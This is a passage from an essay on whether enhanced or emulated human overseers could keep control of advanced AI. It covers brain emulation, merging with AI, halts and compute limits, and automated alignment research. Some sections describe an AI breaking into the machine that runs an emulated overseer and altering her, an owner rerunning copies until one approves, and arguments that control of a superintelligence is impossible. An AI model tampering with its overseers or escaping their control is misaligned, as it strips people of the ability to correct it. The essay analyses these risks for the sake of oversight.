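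*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts the current cost of mapping a neuron in a small animal at about $100. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron for the total to be around a billion dollars. Checking a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, though a Google tool released in 2025 cuts such work by a factor of about 80.

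Computers can already run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed. They extrapolated the wiring from a coarse scan of one team member's brain. They were testing computing capacity, and there is no reason to expect the simulation to think like him.

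Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could take three to eight years. His optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains without preserving anyone's personality. That would undermine Salamon's plan to choose trustworthy candidates, because the emulation wouldn't be a copy of the person chosen.

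*Will whole brain emulation matter* expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most mental work) to arrive before emulation. AGI could then speed up emulation, but the essay estimates that the physical work would still take at least six months, and more realistically over a year. An emulated overseer would therefore arrive after the AGI she was meant to oversee. If that AGI had also designed the software used to scan and simulate her, people could not trust her without first trusting the AGI.

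### The fly that walked on video

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more careful. The company connected an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to an existing model of its body. Virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body. The software converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom", and controllers in the body model carry them out. Eon Systems acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the visual activity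 it displays is "somewhat decorative".

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the controllers produce most of the behavior. A real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into movements, and Eon's model has none of them. A script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes a similar criticism. It says a test should compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly, and asks whether the model has a particular fly's memories.

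In *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The body walked, even though worms have no legs. One reviewer wanted the team to replace the worm's wiring with random connections to test whether it contributed anything. Another suggested that the worm's natural rhythms might have helped. So the experiment shows that convincing walking doesn't prove an emulation is faithful, but it doesn't show that the worm's wiring was irrelevant.

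Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. That is reasonable for a research programme, but by that standard the published brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. The level matters for oversight because if software turned an emulated overseer's confused signals into sensible-looking decisions, her approvals could look normal even though she understood nothing.

A rough emulation might still be good enough. One commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that artificial networks tolerate noise and missing parts, and that real brains should be at least as robust. Another replies that networks tolerate errors when the errors are independent and cancel out. A tiny dose of LSD shifts signalling throughout the brain in a similar way, and the person's experience changes completely. An emulation that applied the same wrong rule to every synapse would have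 the same kind of error.

### A day that lasts 2.7 years

Suppose researchers solve all of this and run a faithful emulation of the bookkeeper at 1,000 times human speed. One calendar day would give her 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years. The table compares this with a fivefold speed-up, the highest predicted for current hardware in *Will whole brain emulation matter*.

| | Ordinary speed | 5 times | 1,000 times |
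|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking time in one calendar day | 1 day | 5 days | 2.7 years |
| Thinking time per payment, at 40 a minute | 1.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Calendar time to read the Hugging Face agents' messages | 486 hours | 97 hours | 29 minutes |
| Her experience of waiting for a week-long laboratory test | 1 week | 5 weeks | 19 years |

The lower figure arises because the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. With about 20,000 chips, the calculation for each step takes roughly 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step has 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for communication. At ten times, each step has 10 microseconds, which is too little for the calculation alone. At 1,000 times, each step has 0.1 microseconds, while a message between chips and back takes about 1 microsecond.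 Specialised chips or simpler neuron models might avoid this limit, but the 1,000-fold speed is an assumption, and nobody has designed a machine that would achieve it.

At that speed, the bookkeeper could investigate every payment thoroughly. An AI's one-second reply would seem to her to take nearly 17 minutes, so the AI couldn't hurry her. She could study an unfamiliar subject for two years and return with a decision the next day. Extra time can therefore help her understand some things, provided that a person with her abilities could eventually understand them.

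Some problems may be beyond her however long she thinks. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Correspondence chess players have days for each move, but their own ideas now almost never decide a top game. More time also doesn't reveal evidence the AI has hidden or speed up physical experiments. Someone could spare her the 19-year wait by pausing her until the result came in, but she would miss whatever the AI did meanwhile.

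Even a thousandfold gain is temporary if the AI keeps improving. If speed counted fully as ability, the earlier formula with a four-month doubling time would give the emulated overseer about 40 more months, enough for the AI to double about ten times. Running a thousand times faster, she would experience those months as more than 3,000 years.

Copying and restoring the bookkeeper would help with attention, which speed alone doesn't improve. The firm could save her state on a good morning and start a fresh copy for each payment, so no copy would have to approve three hundred payments in a row. But a fresh copy wouldn't remember that a supplier changed its bank details last week, so the firm would have to tell her. Auditors could give thousands of copies the same planted errors and measure how often she catches them. Adding more copies won't help if they all overlook the same trick.

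### Brain research that helps AI first

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* agrees that a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad and is the more likely outcome. AI developers might take a discovery about how the brain learns and use it without copying anyone's memories or motives. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* gives the example of the algorithms used by cortical columns, small groups of cells that repeat across the cortex. Understanding these algorithms could lead to brain-inspired AGI before anyone emulated a particular person.

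One reply is that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it, as Sandberg and Bostrom say. A wiring diagram alone might give AI developers few usable ideas. But current emulations are missing mainly the rules of learning, which AI developers would probably find most useful.

*Will whole brain emulation matter* sees little danger of emulation research speeding up AI, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. If the effect grew in proportion, a $30 billion programme would bring it forward by 300 days. The real effect might be much smaller, since the later money would go mostly on microscopes and chips, or much larger if the programme discovered something important about learning. I expect the effect to matter less as AI becomes more capable without help from brain research.

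### When the overseer has lived for centuries

At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live through 80 years in 29 days. After about 45 days she would have lived longer than any human ever has. Nobody knows how living that long would affect a person's values, and value drift (gradual change in what she cares about) could be large even if nobody interfered with her.

Suppose she has a 1% chance, in each year she experiences, of losing her commitment to the people she protects. The chance that she still has it would be 97% after one calendar day, 44% after 30 days, and practically zero after a calendar year. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why a risk that seems tolerable in an ordinary career could be unacceptable here.

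She would also have little contact with ordinary people. If someone took five seconds to answer her question, she would experience the wait as 83 minutes. She would probably talk mostly with other emulations or AI systems, and together they might develop a culture that nobody outside could follow.

The obvious way to limit drift is to restore the emulated overseer regularly to a saved state. This also erases what she has learned, which could include the reason for distrusting the AI. Alternatively, a copy saved on her first day could review her later decisions. The copy might notice if she had become careless or cruel. But if she had changed her mind for good reasons that took 50 years to understand, the copy might be unable to tell this from corruption.

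A group of copies can also drift when no individual changes. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which emulations do nearly all the work. Since employers can copy a worker for little more than the cost of the hardware, competition drives wages down to roughly what it costs to run an emulation. Employers mostly copy the few most productive people. Many copies do one short task and then end or retire to a slower speed.

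An overseer would be under the same pressure. Because hasty reviewers finish sooner than careful ones, owners might increase their number by 10% a month relative to the careful ones. If the two groups started out equal in size, there would be almost ten hasty reviewers for every careful one after two years, even with no reviewer becoming less honest.

In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) warns that emulations could multiply extremely quickly if computing power were abundant, and could create more capable successors. He therefore thinks it would be reassuring if the first emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, but thinks it might help people build safe AI.

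Hanson's economy depends on emulations being the cheapest capable workers. *Will whole brain emulation matter* estimates that running an emulation at five times human speed would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $8,000 per hour of thought, compared with $200 for a senior professional. It predicts that AI will also be much cheaper than emulations. If these estimates are right, there might be no emulation economy, but owners would have even more reason to remove emulated overseers as a bottleneck.

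### Who controls the overseer's computer

At $40,000 an hour, one emulation would cost about $350 million a year. Few organisations besides governments and large technology companies could pay for that, so her owner might well be the company whose AI she oversees.

That owner would have far more power over her than an employer has over a human employee. He could pause her just before she rejected a plan, or restart her from a point before she noticed the problem. With enough knowledge of her circuits, he could make her more trusting. He would also control everything she saw, so she might not be able to tell whether a plan was real or a test.

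The owner might not even need to edit her. Suppose she would approve a dangerous plan in one run out of ten, depending on the order in which she read the documents. If he ran 22 copies, each with a different order, he would have a 90% chance of getting at least one approval. He could then show regulators one approval and delete the other copies. The approval would be her own honest judgement, but she would have no power over the outcome, because her refusals would never count.

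Outsiders could make this harder. A regulator could hold her saved state and require a record of every run, including those that ended in refusal. If the record included every input and random number, the regulator could repeat the run and check that she reached the same decision, though each check would take as much computing as the original run. Several organisations could also divide the hardware between them, so that none could restart her alone. These measures depend on someone finding any computers the owner hasn't declared.

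The AI might also get into the computer she runs on, as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's, and alter her directly, much as it could alter a person through an implant that writes to the brain. Keeping her on an isolated machine would reduce this risk, but she would still need to receive information about the AI and send back commands.

Legal rights against editing, copying and deletion would give an emulated overseer more independence, but they would also stop people from testing copies of her or restoring an earlier version if her values drifted. A possible compromise is to give those powers to an independent court, which could approve a reset but couldn't profit from the AI's work. The judges would still think at ordinary human speed. If they took a week to decide whether her values had changed, she would experience another 19 years in that time unless they paused her, and while she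 was paused nobody would oversee the AI at her speed.

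## How enhancement is used to argue for building, slowing or stopping AI

Enhancements take time to develop, and AI companies build more capable systems in the meantime. People who agree that enhancement is worth pursuing still disagree about whether to let the companies continue. Some want to build advanced AI and merge with it, while others want to stop AI development and use the time to make people more capable. Still others would rather limit what AI can do, or give the hardest safety research to AI systems, and they see enhancing people as either a side issue or a slower alternative.

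### Build AI and merge with it

The case for merging with AI begins with the claim that nobody can stop its development. Only a very powerful world government could find every small group experimenting with a few graphics chips, and no such government exists. So somebody will eventually build a system that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, and people will need a much closer connection to it than a keyboard to compete with it. Musk supports merging because human communication is slow, and Altman because he expects that two dominant species would fight.

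Merging is also easier to start, because one company can begin work on implants by itself, while a halt needs rival companies and governments to agree. Merging might help with a problem that alignment doesn't solve, which is that a superintelligence that obeys its owners would also obey cruel ones. If many other people had similar abilities, they could resist.

*We have to Upgrade* estimated in 2023 that people had about six years of control left, with three or four until AGI and two or three more before they lost control. It concluded that more people concerned about AI safety should work on brain-computer interfaces. But those six years end in 2029, and Neuralink's pivotal trial and the review after it could hardly finish before late that year. Even then, the product would only let paralysed people control a computer. If AI can't be slowed down, implants will have to develop faster than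 they are now to be ready in time.

Competition would also continue after the merge. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a lecture that gives its author's own views, describes a hypothetical company whose AI does nearly everything better than human competitors, even when those humans augment their work with AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. A merged worker is one kind of augmented human, so she would face the same pressure unless she still added something the AI lacked.

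Yampolskiy objects that some paths have no "undo" button. He thinks people should be able to reverse any decision they make about AI, which might be very hard for a society that had merged with its machines. He also argues that no form of control over a superintelligence is both safe and desirable, because each either leads to disaster or requires people to become something "not compatible with being human." Kurzweil would probably not see this as an objection, because he thinks people who merge with machines are still human.

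The claim that nobody can stop AI is also partly a prediction about what people will do if they believe it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes how each participant in a race feels unable to stop while the others continue. But he gives the end of the Cold War as an example of rivals escaping such a race. Once the United States and the Soviet Union realised that neither could win a nuclear war, they agreed to significant arms reductions.

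### Stop AI, then enhance people

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that enhanced humans could keep up with AI. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they compare enhanced humans with cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when the Ford Model T went on sale. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but engineers would not have built one by about the time the car arrived, even if they had started two to twenty years before the first mass-market car. Similarly, they argue, if an implant let a person control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

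The comparison between a horse and a car is convincing about speed, because a horse has to keep the body it was born with, while a car's designers can start from nothing. But an overseer's job is more like driving than racing. A driver is much slower than the car and still controls it, because the car responds to the wheel and has no aims of its own. So the comparison doesn't by itself show that a slower human must lose control. That conclusion also depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people are nowhere close to knowing how to align a superintelligence.

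They nevertheless want more research on human enhancement, to make use of the time a halt would provide. If Anyone Builds It argues that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and can't run alongside AI development. Even if weaker AI systems helped biologists create such people, the new researchers probably couldn't solve alignment quickly in the middle of an arms race. They would need many colleagues and years or decades to work. The book therefore calls for shutting down frontier AI development first.

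Their case for a halt doesn't depend on genetic enhancement working. They also recommend investing in several other approaches, and say that someone who wants to ban human enhancement can still join them in stopping AI. The small gains from embryo selection so far are therefore little evidence against a halt, but they do weaken the case for genetic enhancement as one use of the extra time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

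The worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a halt that leaves them out. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume work only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing to China.

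The benefits lost during a halt are harder to dismiss, especially if it lasts decades. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long halt could mean many more such deaths if AI would otherwise speed up medicine. A long halt would also be difficult to maintain. A 25-year halt, roughly long enough for a first generation of enhanced children to grow up and train, would have to continue through at least six American presidential elections.

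### Keep AI limited

Aguirre wants to avoid the race without giving up AI. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system that lacks one of these might be manageable, such as one that is very capable but narrow, or one that is general and capable but can't act by itself. He calls such systems Tool AI and thinks they could provide almost everything people want from advanced AI, though cures for diseases would take longer.

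To enforce this, he proposes legal limits on computation, which regulators can measure more easily than intelligence. The starting limits would be a total of 10^27 arithmetic operations going into any AI output, and 10^20 per second while the system runs. Developers of systems with all three dangerous properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful.

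Better software is the main difficulty with limiting the computation AI can use. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that applied to the most capable AI, a system that needed 10^27 operations today would need about 98 times fewer after five years, so the limit would have to fall to about 10^25 to keep it out. Aguirre accepts that his limits would become harder to maintain, and hopes they would allow time for other rules.

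Tool AI is a form of enhancement in the broad sense, since it makes experts more effective while leaving decisions to them. Aguirre is less supportive of biological methods. He lists human bioengineering, along with weapons of mass destruction, among the things people have already set limits on.

His later essay *Control Inversion* argues that people could not control a superintelligence at all. It says meaningful human control requires five properties. The table covers how far each would improve if the overseer became faster and more intelligent.

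| Property | What enhancement might change |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | She could understand more of the system, up to whatever limit her mind has |
| Goal modification | She might find better ways to change its aims, but it could still resist them |
| Behavioural boundaries | She might design better limits, but they have to hold when she isn't watching |
| Decision override | She could spot a bad decision sooner, but the override still has to work |
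| Emergency shutdown | She could react sooner, but other people might be unable to manage without the system |

Enhancement helps most with comprehensibility. The other properties depend at least partly on the machine and on the organisation around it.

The essay gives three arguments against control, and enhancement affects them differently. One is that control puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. Enhancement would make an overseer a stronger opponent, which could help a lot against a system only slightly ahead of her, but the advantage would be temporary if the system kept improving, as with implants.

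*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a sufficiently capable AI agent might choose to accept correction because this preserves human trust. That would be welcome, but the overseer's control would then depend on the agent's continued agreement, however intelligent the overseer was.

Another of Aguirre's arguments applies even to a perfectly aligned superintelligence. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth the rate of her staff. While she sits through a one-hour meeting, they work for 50 hours, or more than six working days. If an enhancement doubled her speed, they would work for 25 hours. If it multiplied her speed by five, the largest speedup predicted for brain emulations on current hardware, they would still work for ten.

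In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two would be too different for "control" to mean anything. Making the fern faster wouldn't remove that difference. Enhancement would have to change what the overseer can understand as well as how quickly she thinks, and nobody has shown how to do that on anything like the necessary scale.

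Aguirre supports the comparison with Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs roughly as many different responses as the system has ways to vary. Suppose an AI can go wrong in 100 ways, each needing its own remedy, and an overseer knows 10 of the remedies. If enhancement doubled that number, she could deal with 20 of the problems. But if she can switch the system off, and being off is acceptable in every case, that single remedy covers all 100. The law therefore gives more reason to doubt that people could steer a superintelligence in detail than to doubt that they could stop it.

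Stopping can also be difficult because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an organisation may keep the authority to shut down a system but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The paper treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, which can include limited permissions, automatic monitoring and tested emergency procedures. A hospital that can still run on paper for a week is better able to shut down its AI than one that can't, however intelligent the person in charge is.

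Aguirre's remaining argument is that competition rewards companies and armies for delegating more to AI. He describes a boss whose AI gives good advice "over and over again" and asks when the boss's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Enhancing human overseers does little to prevent this, since a company in a close race would still save money by removing them.

Aguirre says that the impossibility of control only "approaches a mathematical fact", because researchers have not checked the formal results as thoroughly as those in pure mathematics. *Control Inversion* also says that developers might build a controllable superintelligence through formal proofs, extreme care and gradual increases in capability, but they would have to reverse most of their current practices. This approach would not require an enhanced overseer, though more capable mathematicians might find the proofs more easily.

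### Let AI do the research

AI companies can get more capable researchers sooner by using AI than by enhancing people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written about both enhanced humans and AI as possible sources of labour for AI safety. Enhanced people start with human motives, but the first genetically enhanced researchers are at least twenty years away. Companies can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher as soon as they have trained one. The choice depends on whether it is easier to wait for enhanced people or to make AI trustworthy enough to use.

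A project from Anthropic's fellows programme shows what AI agents can already do as researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to correct ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve a model's results on several safety tests at once without much loss of general ability.

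The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original. Giving the agents people's ideas as a starting point did not improve the results. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers."

This finding applies only to giving an agent a person's first idea. A person who worked on the problem for months could revise the idea after each result. The faults could also be measured with existing public benchmarks, so the agents could find out whether a method had worked. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to such well-characterised failures. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is about problems that have no such test, where people couldn't tell a good proposal from a bad one.

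The usual reply is to go step by step, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. Aguirre answers by extending the fern example, so that the fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Every step might seem to work, but the company would do what the fern wants only to the extent that its leaders happened to care about ferns. The example assumes that each person mostly follows their own wishes. If researchers could check at every step that the next system had kept the original aims, the chain would be much more reliable.

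Enhanced humans could help as reviewers who decide which of the AI agents' research results to trust, without having to compete with the agents as researchers. As with AI critics, this works only where the reviewers can confirm the AI's claims.

The proposal also raises the question of who makes the final decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz's December 2026 post *Being Against Handoverism* reviews the dispute over whether AI companies are in effect planning to let AI take charge. He reports that Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitoring, and aligned systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this needs a limit on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. The only less doomed alternative to a handover that Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligence.

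### What a delay of a year or two could allow

Many of these positions require more time, but the amount varies widely. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow AI improvement without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks researchers can gain almost endless insight from current models.

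His November essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. Lifland thinks this would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. These are median results from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

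Two years is about a tenth of the time the fastest genetic route would need. It would barely be long enough for the next stage of development of implants and emulation.

| Enhancement | When it could help overseers | Useful within two years? |
|---|---|---|
| AI critics, with planted errors to test the reviewers | now | yes |
| Teaching people what AI systems have learned | possibly within months | perhaps, for particular skills |
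| Implants for people without disabilities | after 2029, since medical use has to come first | no |
| Embryo selection | about 2047 at the earliest | no |
| Brain emulation | late 2040s on an optimistic estimate | no |

The enhancement methods that fit within a short delay are mostly tools and training, and the delay could make the tools more valuable. If tools double the amount of work a safety team can check, the team can do two ordinary years' worth of checking in one year, and four if a delay gives it a second year.

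niplav's objection to implants, that AI developers would use them too, also applies to tools. A waiting period would partly answer it. As Amodei describes the rule, companies could not use the new model to make future models more capable, but the rule says nothing against using it to look for faults in existing ones. The distinction may be hard to enforce, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful.

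A delay also has uses that don't depend on enhancement. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, thinks AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two. In Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until the world has the security, governance and risk management needed for a longer slowdown later, when it matters most.

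### Who would be enhanced

If enhancement worked, armed forces and large companies would probably use it on overseers first. Yasmin Afina's *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (2019) lists Russia, China and South Korea among the countries then investigating brain-machine interfaces. In 2014, Britain's Ministry of Defence expected new ways to connect "the able-bodied to machines and computers." But early use isn't inevitable. Aguirre points out that armies have chosen not to create genetically engineered soldiers, though doing so is probably possible.

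People who supervise armed drones would be obvious early candidates for enhancement. A brain-computer interface might let them step in faster when an AI was about to attack the wrong target. But connecting a person so closely to a weapon could undermine human moral agency in the use of force, because it would be harder to tell whether the person or the weapon had acted. Drone pilots could also lose their status as noncombatants. So even if the device improved supervision, it could leave the supervisor and the people she was meant to protect worse off.

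Employers might press overseers into being enhanced. In *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy* (2008), Henry Greely and colleagues argued that policy should prohibit such coercion except in specific occupations where enhancement would bring substantial gains in safety. Overseeing advanced AI could easily qualify. But the paper was about drugs, which a person can stop taking when she changes jobs. Removing an implant takes another operation, and nobody can reverse the choice of an embryo.

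Employers can pressure workers to accept enhancement without ordering them to. Suppose a firm offers its bookkeepers a free implant, and those who accept can check 60 payments an hour instead of 30. If the firm then sets a target of 50, bookkeepers can still refuse the implant, but they can't keep their jobs without it. Greely and colleagues wanted policy to discourage this kind of indirect coercion too. Such pressure is also bad for oversight, because a worker who resents her implant, or fears losing access to it, may be less willing to reject her employer's plans.

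People without enhancement could gradually lose influence even if they kept their rights. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a similar process in which a superintelligence shares in government, and its routine work displaces the human institutions below it as it performs better on more problems. The paper adds that emergency powers since the Roman dictators have tended to expand when the conditions that kept them stable weakened. Enhanced people could displace others in the same way, though their advantage would probably be smaller, and courts, elections and rivals would have a better chance of restraining them.

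Equal votes offer some protection, because a citizen can vote against an official who is more intelligent than she is. But she would find it harder to decide how to vote on an AI system if every expert who could explain it was enhanced and worked for the system's owner. Aguirre complains that nearly all of humanity is already excluded from the discussion about AGI. That discussion does not yet include anyone enhanced by more than software.
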